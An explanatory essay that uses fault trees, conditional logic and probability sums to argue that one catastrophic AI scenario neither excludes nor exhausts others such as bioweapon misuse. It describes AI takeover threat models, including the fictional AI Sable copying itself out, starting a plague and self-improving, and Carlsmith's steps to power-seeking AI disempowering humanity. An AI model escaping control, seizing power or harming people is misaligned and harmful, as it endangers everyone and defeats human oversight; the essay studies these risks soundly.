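# Does one catastrophic AI risk scenario rule out or exhaust the others?

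## The question and the terms it needs

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will contribute to harm across a whole society or the world. Researchers, company heads and campaigners have described many ways this could happen, but public debate tends to focus on one. In that scenario, a developer builds a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The system pursues goals that nobody intended (specialists call this misalignment), and people lose control of it and die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

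Suppose Ana and Ben read the book. It convinces Ana, who concludes that AI is safe as long as nobody builds a superintelligence. Ben finds it far-fetched and concludes that AI poses no catastrophic danger. Both assume that the book's scenario is the only way AI could cause a catastrophe.

Real arguments come close to both. A late-2024 newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, recommended "Tool AI", which stays under human control, over AI that beats people at thinking in general. It said Tool AI would bring the benefits of advanced AI "without the catastrophic risks". A reader who took that claim literally would hold Ana's view outright. The institute's staff probably do not, since the institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies and the same newsletter covered deepfakes and autonomous weapons.

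US President Donald Trump reasoned somewhat like Ben on 14 September 2026, when he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he added that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Another post that day, which appears in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), pictured robots "marching into our Cities". One of the warnings circulating at the time was an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That scenario involves no marching robots and humanity survives it, but Trump's post grouped it with the other warnings under the words "all other things bad".

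### Exclusion, exhaustion and evidence

Ana and Ben have each treated three separate questions as one. The first is whether one scenario excludes the others, so that they cannot all be real dangers. The second is whether it exhausts them, so that no catastrophic risk remains once we set it aside. The third is whether establishing or refuting it is evidence about the others.

Exclusion is the easiest to deal with. Heart disease and cancer can both threaten the same patient, even if only one of them kills her. Similarly, an AI takeover in one decade might prevent an engineered pandemic in the next because no one would be left to infect, but the pandemic would still have been a danger beforehand. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks, meaning that whichever happens first prevents the other.

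Ana's conclusion needs the stronger claim that superintelligence exhausts the danger, which some people who share her fear of it reject. *Engineering the future* is a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that argues for closing "the Gates" to superintelligence, and it lists risks that would still need managing afterwards. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find and pay a team of chemists willing to break the law, but a capable enough AI tool could replace the team. Tools could also impersonate people on a scale that disrupts public debate, or concentrate power in a few companies and governments. The chapter illustrates the point that tools are not automatically safe by comparing "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger".

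Ben's side has its dissenters too. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". But they accepted that AI could contribute to the deaths of many people, potentially millions. Their example was AI in an automated nuclear strike system, and they thought a flawed, not very intelligent system was more likely to cause that disaster than a superintelligent one. So people who flatly disagree about the rogue AI scenario agree that others exist. Their agreement proves little by itself, but developers' actions are better evidence. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) record in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.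 Those companies were worried about misuse, meaning people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, and none of the models was a superintelligence.

It is harder to say whether evidence about one scenario bears on the others, because that depends on why someone accepts or rejects the scenario. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, at least until machines had automated all the work AI depends on, because people mine the metals, build the chips and run the power plants. If that is right, it weakens the takeover scenario, but not the scenario in which a terrorist uses a chatbot to cause a catastrophe, since the terrorist doesn't need an automated economy.

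A different ground for doubt, that AI progress is slowing, has not held up. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that progress was slowing and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Within a year, Bengio and colleagues reported that general-purpose AI was improving faster than many experts had anticipated. In September 2026, according to ABC News, Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down. A slowdown would have been reassuring about several dangers at once, since weaker AI is less dangerous in most hands. Anyone who took general comfort from it has now lost that comfort about misuse and cyberattacks as well as takeover.

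### Hazard, scenario, pathway, risk

Engineers and risk analysts supplied most of the vocabulary for sorting such claims. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as petrol in a garage or an AI model that can explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard slightly differently, as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which fits releasing the model better than the model itself. A *scenario* is one described course of events that ends in harm. A *pathway* is the chain of causes that links the hazard to the harm.

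Many scenarios can share one pathway. In one, a doomsday sect gets a model's help to make a virus and releases it in an airport. In another, a resentful laboratory technician does the same in a different country ten years later. The people and motives differ, but in both cases dangerous know-how reaches someone who wants to use it, that person makes the pathogen, and it spreads before anyone can contain it. A safeguard that keeps the know-how from getting out would prevent both, but a flaw in one scenario doesn't make the other less plausible. Even if airports are a poor place to release a virus, the technician remains a threat. Similarly, Ben may be right that robots will never march into cities, but the loss of human control over AI agents would still be a pathway with many other scenarios.

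Bengio and colleagues define *risk* as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* breaks it into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A model with dangerous knowledge on a computer that nobody can reach is a serious hazard but a small risk. The order of the questions matters because a scenario that nobody thinks of when answering the first is never given a probability, which has the same effect on the final sum as a probability of zero.

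### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers often draw the things that can go wrong as trees. An *event tree* starts with a first failure and branches on what happens next. If a frying pan catches fire, the tree branches on whether the smoke alarm sounds and, if it does, on whether someone smothers the flames. Each path ends with either a ruined pan or a burning house. As an invented example, suppose the alarm works nine times in ten, a person who hears it puts the fire out eight times in ten, and nobody comes in time without an alarm. The house then burns in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 of all pan fires. For a reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree*, the paths end in either a safe recovery or damage to the core.

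A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, from an outcome, the *top event*, back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, joined with AND and OR. The house burns down if a fire starts AND nobody puts it out. A fire starts if the pan ignites OR the toaster shorts OR a candle catches the curtain. Nobody puts it out if the alarm has a flat battery OR everyone is away. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree* defines the method, analysts extend the tree down to parts whose failure rates they have data for.

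The effect of removing a cause depends on where it sits in the drawing. Without the frying pan, the toaster can still burn the house down, because an OR joins them. If somebody always puts fires out, the pan, the toaster and the candle all stop mattering, because extinguishing sits under the AND. Ana's conclusion would follow if superintelligence were an AND condition for every AI catastrophe. If it is one cause among several under an OR, preventing it removes one branch.

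Whether superintelligence is a necessary condition may depend on the top event, meaning the outcome being analyzed. It looks much more like a necessary condition for "an AI system exterminates humanity on its own initiative" than for "AI contributes to a disaster that kills millions". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a similar view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They accept that some loss-of-control scenarios need abilities far beyond those of present systems, but say other dangers come from the scale on which people deploy AI, the access they give it and how much institutions depend on it. They add that this does not show that moderately capable AI could cause a permanent, civilization-ending outcome. To show that, someone would have to trace the pathway from such AI to that outcome.

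### The end states

*Catastrophic risk* is the broader term. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition but generally involve serious damage to human well-being across the world, and only some would end in extinction. *Existential catastrophe* is a narrower term for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape or recover its future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers defining the term by extinction alone and finds that this leaves out outcomes that analysts worry about at least as much.

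The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* explains the idea by comparison with a single life. A person can endure some misfortunes and recover or learn to cope. Others are terminal, and Bostrom's examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. These correspond fairly well to the three end states that writers on the subject usually distinguish.

Extinction means that no living human remains. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this strictly, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Engineered diseases, for example, could cause extinction if they reached every population on Earth, including those on remote islands, and left no survivors.

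Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilization. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that brings down civilization and ruins the environment, making recovery impossible.

Permanent disempowerment does not require a disaster. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better or faster, until humans have no realistic way to take those decisions back. This could happen while humans are numerous, healthy and rich.

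Lists of end states differ in some of their entries. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also lists extinction and unrecoverable collapse, but his third entry is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form. A dictator who used AI surveillance to rule the whole world permanently would clearly create a dystopia. Whether this would also be disempowerment depends on whether one person's control counts as humanity's, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be spread among people. A list of three end states can therefore omit a case or leave unclear where it belongs.

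Escaping one ending is also no guarantee against the others, and Sienicki and Sienicki put part of this into a formula. Let C be a civilization-scale disaster that AI helps to cause, E any of their three end states, and Q the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

As a made-up example, suppose the disaster has a 10% chance and humanity would recover from it 95% of the time. The first term is then 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment without any disaster has a 2% chance, the total risk is 2.5%, and someone watching only for disasters would miss four-fifths of it.

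### Why the answer matters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a sentence saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The sentence names an outcome, extinction, but not how AI might cause it. Many readers nonetheless assumed it referred to a rogue superintelligence. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, on the "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", which he said included bioweapons.

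Richards and colleagues were among them, and they replied that money and attention are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. They argued that making extinction a global priority takes effort away from AI's effects on workers, cybersecurity, privacy, biased decisions and misuse by authoritarian states. (Researchers have since run experiments on whether talk of extinction does distract people.) They also claimed that work on existential risk may hamper work on known harms, but not the reverse. This claim is the weak point of their argument, because work on present harms can help prevent extinction only if the two share pathways, in which case work on extinction should also help with present harms. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they say that research on detecting manipulation by AI would be useful in the short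 term.

The same confusion can distort regulation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be safe. The letter had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. Such a ban would address one route to catastrophe, but a legislator who shared Ana's view might think no other regulation was needed. The confusion could also affect limits on publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download and alter. Richards and colleagues wrote that such limits make sense for stopping an autonomous AI from escaping control, but warned that they could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. *Keep The Future Human* calls for limits for a different reason, that people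 can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model and use it to make weapons. That reason would still hold if the escape scenario were refuted.

Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which Bengio and colleagues describe as typically a set of if-then commitments. The company commits to adding safeguards or stopping if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*. Someone has to decide which abilities get a threshold, and a company that thought one scenario was the only danger would have little reason to test for abilities that matter only in other scenarios.

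Funders have less information to guide the choice. Bengio and colleagues report that private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, and that known spending on resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, is small by comparison. They add that targeted measures are difficult to design without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. A funder who cannot tell whether Ana or Ben is closer to the truth therefore has a reason to put some money into things like disease surveillance and backup power, which would be useful in many scenarios, including some that don't involve AI.

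## What follows from a conditional claim of danger, and what does not

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out most of its central claim. Kraus (2025) quotes the full version in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security website Lawfare. The claim is that if people create an artificial superintelligence with methods similar to today's, and understand AI about as well as they do now, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", no matter who the builders are or which country they work in.

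This is a conditional claim of danger (if X happens, catastrophe follows), and its condition is narrower than the title suggests. It does not cover a superintelligence that people build decades from now with methods that let them read and set its goals. It also does not cover any AI system on sale when the book came out, and Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares were not worried about those systems.

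On the book's website, in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they also forecast that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. To get from the conditional claim to this forecast, they need the further premise that somebody will build the machine soon. A reader who expects a worldwide ban to hold could accept the claim and reject the forecast.

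On the same page, they call nuclear war and bioterrorism real threats and write, "The world is, unfortunately, big enough for multiple issues." They think superintelligence differs because companies are racing to build it, whereas investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses. They give this as a reason for urgency, but add, "We aren't saying that other issues should be ignored." Ana finished the book believing that AI is safe as long as nobody builds a superintelligence, but that belief did not come from its authors.

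### Four inferences

*Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) uses the everyday conditional that if a car's battery is dead, the car won't start. If that is true, a driver who finds the battery dead knows that the car won't start, and a driver whose car starts knows that the battery isn't dead. Both inferences are valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. But a driver with a good battery can't be sure that the car will start, because the tank may be empty. For the same reason, a driver whose car won't start can't be sure that the battery is dead.

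The same reasoning applies to superintelligence as to the battery. Someone who accepts the conditional claim and learns that a company has built superintelligence by present methods must conclude, by *modus ponens*, that everyone will die. To avoid this conclusion, they must reject the claim or deny that the company has built what it says it has.

Suppose instead that the disaster has not happened. If the claim is true, we can validly infer by *modus tollens* only that nobody has built the machine, or at least that nobody built it long ago, since the claim doesn't specify how soon the disaster would come. A sceptic who points out that the warnings are years old and everyone is still here has not weakened the claim, just as a car that starts every morning is no evidence that dead batteries are harmless. Observation could refute the claim only if someone built a superintelligence by present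 methods and people survived it.

Reasoning backward from the disaster to its cause is *affirming the consequent*. Godden and Zenker quote Aristotle's example: rain makes the ground wet, so people who see wet ground suppose that it has rained. Nobody would survive human extinction to make this mistake about it, but people could make it about smaller disasters. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI named Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and Kraus points out that nobody ever suspects an AI. Investigators who had read the book and blamed an AI at once would be reasoning just as badly, since plagues also come from animals, laboratory accidents and human attackers.

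Ana's step is *denying the antecedent* (the "if" part). She reasons that nobody builds the machine, so the disaster doesn't come. One possible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to show that this is invalid. Sable's story contains one if we stop it early. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts the plague, and only afterwards improves itself into a true superintelligence. If engineers found and deleted every copy the week before that last step, nobody would have built a superintelligence and the book's claim would not be refuted, but the plague would still be spreading. A reader might object that Sable is already superhuman in some ways, and so too close to a superintelligence to count. In that case, the counterexample could instead be a doomsday sect using a much weaker model, or a nuclear war without any AI.

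Ana also moves from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the death of everyone to a conclusion about any catastrophe. Even if only superintelligence could kill everyone, a plague could still kill a billion people.

### How much risk the claim leaves open

Probabilities show the size of Ana's mistake as well as its form. Let D be the disaster, and let B be the event that someone builds a superintelligence by present methods. P(D|B) is the probability of D if B happens. Since B either happens or doesn't,

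P(D) = P(D|B)P(B) + P(D|not B)P(not B).

Each term multiplies the chance of a situation by the chance of disaster in that situation. As a made-up example, suppose the disaster has a 90% chance if someone builds the machine and a 5% chance if nobody does, and that the chance of anyone building it is 50%. Then P(D) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475, or 47.5%. If the world makes sure that nobody ever builds it, P(B) falls to zero and P(D) falls to 5%. The ban is well worth having because it removes almost nine-tenths of the risk, but the remaining 5% chance of catastrophe is still serious.

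Yudkowsky and Soares's claim concerns only one of these numbers, the 90%, which is a cautious version of their near-certainty. It doesn't limit how great the danger is if nobody builds the machine. The table varies that danger and keeps the 90% and the 50% fixed.

| Chance of disaster if nobody builds it | Total risk | Risk left after a successful ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 5% |
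| 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The conditional claim is true in every row, but Ana is right only in the top one. The bottom row is like a car with no engine, which won't start whether or not the battery is dead.

In the first three rows, news that nobody will build the machine is still good news. The philosopher Stone relied on this in a 2012 paper that defended denying the antecedent as a form of argument. He argued that if A makes C more likely, then ruling out A should make C less likely. That is mathematically correct, but C can become less likely and remain likely. In the third row, the ban cuts the risk from 75% to 60%, so disaster is still more likely than not. Godden and Zenker reply to Stone that the strength of the argument depends on how often C happens without A, which the arguer has not stated. Their example is "if something is an orchid, then it is a plant". At an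 orchid show, "not an orchid, so not a plant" is a decent guess, but in a forest it is a very poor one.

The sum also simplifies by holding the 5% fixed no matter how the world avoids building the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Such a treaty might hold back weaker models that could help a bioterrorist, cutting the 5% to 4%, while a war over enforcing it might raise the figure to 8%. The sum also combines all the other dangers into one number, although they act over time and can interfere with one another. Even if superintelligence outweighs them all, that would only make the second term small, and Ana needs it to be zero.

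### Why "if" sounds like "only if"

Ordinary conversation encourages Ana's mistake. In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most children would assume they won't get the money if they don't mow. Geis and Zwicky called this an invited inference, because listeners add it to what was said. Nadathur (2013), in *If . . . (and Only If)*, shows that the speaker isn't committed to it. The parent has lied if the child mows the lawn and doesn't get paid, but nobody would call the parent a liar for paying a child who did nothing. A speaker can also cancel the inference, for instance by promising someone a cookie for making coffee and then adding "Or if you make some tea."

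Geis and Zwicky found the inference in predictions, promises, threats and commands, among others, and Nadathur's list includes warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning, and people who heed a warning usually expect to be safe. The line about a world big enough for multiple issues has the same effect as the remark about tea, but it is on a website, and many people will see only the book's cover.

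von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, doubts that listeners go all the way to "only if" as a matter of routine, and so does *A deflationary account of invited inferences* (2011). Von Fintel imagines a wealthy aunt who promises a C-average student five dollars for a B on the next history test. The student doesn't take care to avoid an A. The message that does come across is weaker: the money won't arrive no matter what, and another C will not earn it.

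On von Fintel's account, whether people hear "if" as "only if" depends on the question the sentence answers. If a sign on a bus reserves a seat for people who are disabled or over 70, passengers assume the list is complete, because the sign answers "who may sit here?" But when someone mentions that John is in Amherst today and a friend replies, "If he's in Amherst, he'll be home late," the friend is answering "what follows from that?", and nobody concludes that being in Amherst is the only thing that ever delays John. Yudkowsky and Soares's title most naturally answers the second kind of question, "what happens if someone builds a superintelligence?" If the same sentence came straight after "how could AI destroy us?" in an interview, it would start to sound as if superintelligence were the only way.

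Experiments give this account mixed support. Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, ran seven experiments with psychology students, about 32 in each. In a typical item, John has taken a test that nobody has graded yet. You ask Mary about it, and she says that if John understood Chapter 5, he did well. In one version, the students had to assume that John did not understand Chapter 5 and decide whether Mary's statement implied that he did not do well. If von Fintel is right, more students should draw that inference when the question to Mary asks for every way John could have done well.

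In one experiment, students read Mary's statement that John would do well on a test if he understood the chapter, and judged whether it followed that he would not do well otherwise. Students who read the statement as an answer to "What are all the ways John could manage to do well on the test?" were not significantly more likely to accept this inference than students who read it as an answer to a question about what might happen if John understood the chapter. Telling students that Mary knew all the ways, and was willing to say, did not produce the full effect either. The full effect appeared only when Mary said explicitly, "That is the ONLY way John could have done well" or "Here are ALL of them". In a follow-up experiment, students thought that Mary's plain answer covered all the ways on only 14.5% of trials.

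The students mostly understood that Mary's list might be incomplete, but many of them denied the antecedent anyway. In the first experiment, where the question was whether John did well, they accepted that inference on about half the trials. Guessing between the two buttons would give the same figure, so the result may reflect confusion more than belief in the inference.

Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, did find that people's interpretation of a conditional depends on the question it answers. Their 98 participants watched videos in which Mary pressed a red, a blue and an orange button while wearing headphones, so that only she heard the sounds. Whatever another character then asked her, she replied that if you press the blue button, it'll play a dog barking. The participants had to say whether the orange button would play a dog barking too. After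 the question "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?", 65% of the answers were "no", as if Mary had said that only the blue one would. The figure was 22% after "What will happen if I press the blue button?" and 29% after a vaguer question about the buttons in general. (These figures leave out the few "yes" answers.) In another experiment, people were more likely to take Mary to mean "only the blue button" if she had tried all three buttons than if she had tried two.

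It isn't obvious why the two teams got different results. Cariani and Rips's students were no readier to accept the invalid steps when an item named the possibilities, such as two brands of fertiliser that might have made plants grow. This suggests that the explanation isn't just that they could think of other ways for John to do well on a test, such as cheating or guessing. The results may differ because Evcen and colleagues' participants watched Mary press every button, whereas the students were at most told that she knew. If so, people are unlikely to read an AI researcher's "if" as "only if", because nobody has tested every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

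People can also make Ana's mistake without any help from the speaker, because they can't think of another cause. Cariani and Rips cite work by Cummins and colleagues (1991), among others, which found that people accept the two invalid inferences more readily when the first event seems necessary for the second, as in "If the butter is heated, then it melts." It is hard to think of another way to melt butter, so butter that nobody has heated is presumably still solid. It is easier to think of other ways to pass a test. Someone who knows about AI risk from only one book may also be unable to think of another cause of catastrophe, and one concrete alternative, such as a terrorist with a chatbot, might help them more than a lesson in logic.

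### When the inference is sound

Sometimes a speaker who says "if" means "only if". A healthy thirty-year-old can safely conclude from the bus sign that the seat is for other people, because whoever wrote the sign knew the rules and had every reason to list them all. We could similarly conclude from a warning about AI that there are no other dangers if the person giving it knew every danger and was trying to name them all, but Yudkowsky and Soares were not trying to do that.

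A list can also be complete in one respect only. In von Fintel's example, someone is asked whether a call at home tonight would be upsetting and replies that it would be if it came after midnight. The caller can infer that ten o'clock isn't too late, but an insult at ten o'clock would still be upsetting. Similarly, an expert might say that an AI would have to be superintelligent to wipe out humanity by itself. That could be a full answer about how capable the AI must be, but it doesn't cover what people might do with weaker systems.

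Someone who concludes that there will be no disaster because nobody will build a superintelligence can make the argument valid by adding the premise that the disaster can come only through superintelligence. But that premise needs its own defence. Godden and Zenker discuss an argument that capital punishment would be justified if it deterred murder, but it doesn't, so it is unjustified. A charitable reader can make this argument valid by adding the premise that only deterrence could justify capital punishment, but somebody who thinks that murderers deserve to die will reject that premise.

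Ana would have to defend the premise that no AI short of superintelligence can contribute to a catastrophe. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse evidently weren't willing to rely on that premise. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that only a superintelligence could exterminate humanity on its own initiative, but this rules out only that one outcome from less capable AI.

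### The reverse error

Ben thinks the book's claim is false and concludes that AI poses no catastrophic danger. He can draw on Kraus, who raises three questions that the book leaves unsettled.

One question is how hard it is to align a superintelligence with its makers' goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small mistakes can be fatal. They also compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Kraus replies that engineers can pause AI training to test how it is going, which no one did with evolution, and that AI systems may themselves help with alignment research.

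Kraus also questions whether a misaligned AI would win, and thinks Sable gets past its obstacles too easily. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes.

In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation, although Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when its training ends. Kraus finds it implausible that people would be this complacent before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

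Kraus concludes that the book's case is unproven, but also that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory". Ben leaves out the second conclusion. Godden and Zenker distinguish showing that we shouldn't accept a conclusion for a particular reason from showing that the opposite is true, and this distinction applies to Ben. For example, a lawyer who discredits the only witness may get the client acquitted without proving that the client was at home that night.

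Suppose the sceptics are right on all three questions. If alignment is easy, AI systems will reliably do what their makers or users want, including when those people are terrorists or dictators. If a misaligned AI can't defeat humanity, it can still do terrible damage while losing, as Sable's plague would have done had the engineers caught it in time. If people recognise the danger before anyone builds a superintelligence, it may be because something has already gone badly wrong. Kraus's examples of disruptions that could alarm the public include autonomous weapons and bioterrorism incidents.

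Refuting the book's claim lowers P(D|B). A complete refutation would lower it from 90% to 5%, the same as the risk if nobody builds the machine, because superintelligence would then add no danger. The total risk would be 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 5%, the same as after Ana's ban. To get below that, Ben would need a further claim, for example that a superintelligence would protect people from pandemics and wars. Even if it protected them perfectly, the half of the cases in which nobody builds one would still contribute 2.5%.

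How far Ben's doubts extend beyond the takeover story depends on his reasons for them. If he doubts it because he thinks the world's biological laboratories are well guarded, and he is right, he has some reason to worry less about engineered plagues too, since good security hinders human thieves as well as Sable.

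## How the probabilities of several catastrophes combine

The sums about Ana's ban packed every danger except superintelligence into a single 5%. Taking that number apart requires two rules for combining probabilities, which correspond to the AND and the OR of a fault tree. When a disaster needs both A and B to happen, its probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

The result can't be larger than the chance of A or the chance of B. When either one is enough, the probability is

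P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction is there because simple addition counts a future twice if both things happen in it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and a 30% chance on Sunday. If it will rain on both days or neither, the chance of rain on at least one day is 30%. If it can rain on only one of the days, the chance is 60%. If the days are independent, so that rain on one makes rain on the other no more or less likely, the chance is 30% + 30% − 9% = 51%, where 9% is the chance of rain on both days. Similarly, for any number of catastrophes, the chance that at least one happens is no smaller than the chance of the most likely one and no larger than the sum of all their chances. A more precise estimate requires knowing how much the catastrophes overlap.

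*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an online reference entry, calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires all of several conditions (AND) and disjunctive if any one of them is enough (OR). It adds that real disasters mix the two. Its examples are two very different estimates of the danger from AI.

### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examines a single scenario in which, by 2070, AI systems seek power for themselves and humanity permanently loses control to them. It treats this scenario as a conjunction of six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

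| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. A safe version is much harder to build than a power-seeking one that looks attractive enough to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
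| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the final 5% estimate. Low-end and high-end guesses for the same six steps produced estimates from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, his estimate had risen above 10%.

Refuting any one of the six steps would bring the result close to zero. If it turned out to be easy to build powerful AI that never tries to seize power, the probability of step 3 would be nearly zero, and so would the result. But Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound, because AI could seize power without all six steps being true, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He did not count scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

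The chain also includes a smaller disaster before the existential one. Someone who is sure that people would always regain control can set step 5 to zero, which removes the existential catastrophe but leaves the 13.5% chance of a trillion dollars of damage.

### Soares's reply

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares argued that 5% was much too low and that the method pushes the answer down. People who want to look reasonably unsure will put each step near 50%. With n steps, the product is then about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He thought the later probabilities should rise towards certainty, because whatever made the early steps come true probably makes the later ones more likely. For instance, a world careless enough to deploy a dangerous AI may well be too careless to contain it.

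He also showed that the same multiplication can be applied to the conditions for survival. Suppose that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers go about it competently. Someone who is unsure might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He chose the numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates. Because survival requires all three conditions, failing any one of them is enough for disaster.

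Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that avoiding ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what human minds can, requires several things to all go right. Researchers have to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that builds AGI first has to tell real solutions from fake ones, under pressure, without leaking the technology. Governments have to avoid getting in the way. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

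Carlsmith answered that some arguments are conjunctive. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and that lightning will then strike you while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. But this applies only when all the parts are necessary, and he doubted that survival requires all three items on Soares's list. A commenter on the 2022 essay pointed out its unstated premise that a rogue AI would be sure to defeat humanity. Without that premise, a failure of alignment might be a disaster that people survive.

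Soares conceded that some requirements can substitute for others, and that they are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet the rest. Three independent requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met, have a 21.6% chance of all being met. That chance rises to 60% if a competent world would meet all three and an incompetent world none.

Most of the gap between the two men, though, comes from the probabilities they give each step, not from AND and OR. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version of his argument, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5%. Soares put his own numbers into the same three steps and got 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. He then tried the six-step version and got 69%. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, while his disagreement with Carlsmith about the three steps accounts for about 72.

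Neither figure is the total risk from AI, since Soares left out misuse too. He was fairly optimistic that a world able to solve all the other problems would handle it. With the probability of ruin already above 90%, misuse could add less than 10 percentage points to the total, however dangerous it was.

### When one catastrophe gets in first

A likely catastrophe can crowd out another in one sense only, as a competing risk that happens first.

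Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI takeover threatens to kill everyone at a steady rate of 2% a year, and an engineered pandemic at 0.2% a year. The two are independent, and both threats last for 50 years. The chance of getting through T years of a danger with a steady rate r is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. (This is the formula for continuously compounded interest with a minus sign.)

If the pandemic were the only danger, its chance of happening within the 50 years would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Adding the takeover raises the combined rate to 2.2% a year, and the chance that one of them happens is 1 − e^(−1.1), or 66.7%. The pandemic accounts for 0.2 of the 2.2, or one-eleventh, so the chance that the pandemic is the one that happens is 66.7% ÷ 11, or 6.1%.

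The probability falls from 9.5% to 6.1% because humanity is expected to survive for fewer years, not because a pathogen has become harder to build. In any year when people are still alive, the risk from the pandemic is the same as before.

| Dangers present | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|
| Takeover and pandemic | 33.3% |
| Takeover only | 36.8% |
| Pandemic only | 90.5% |

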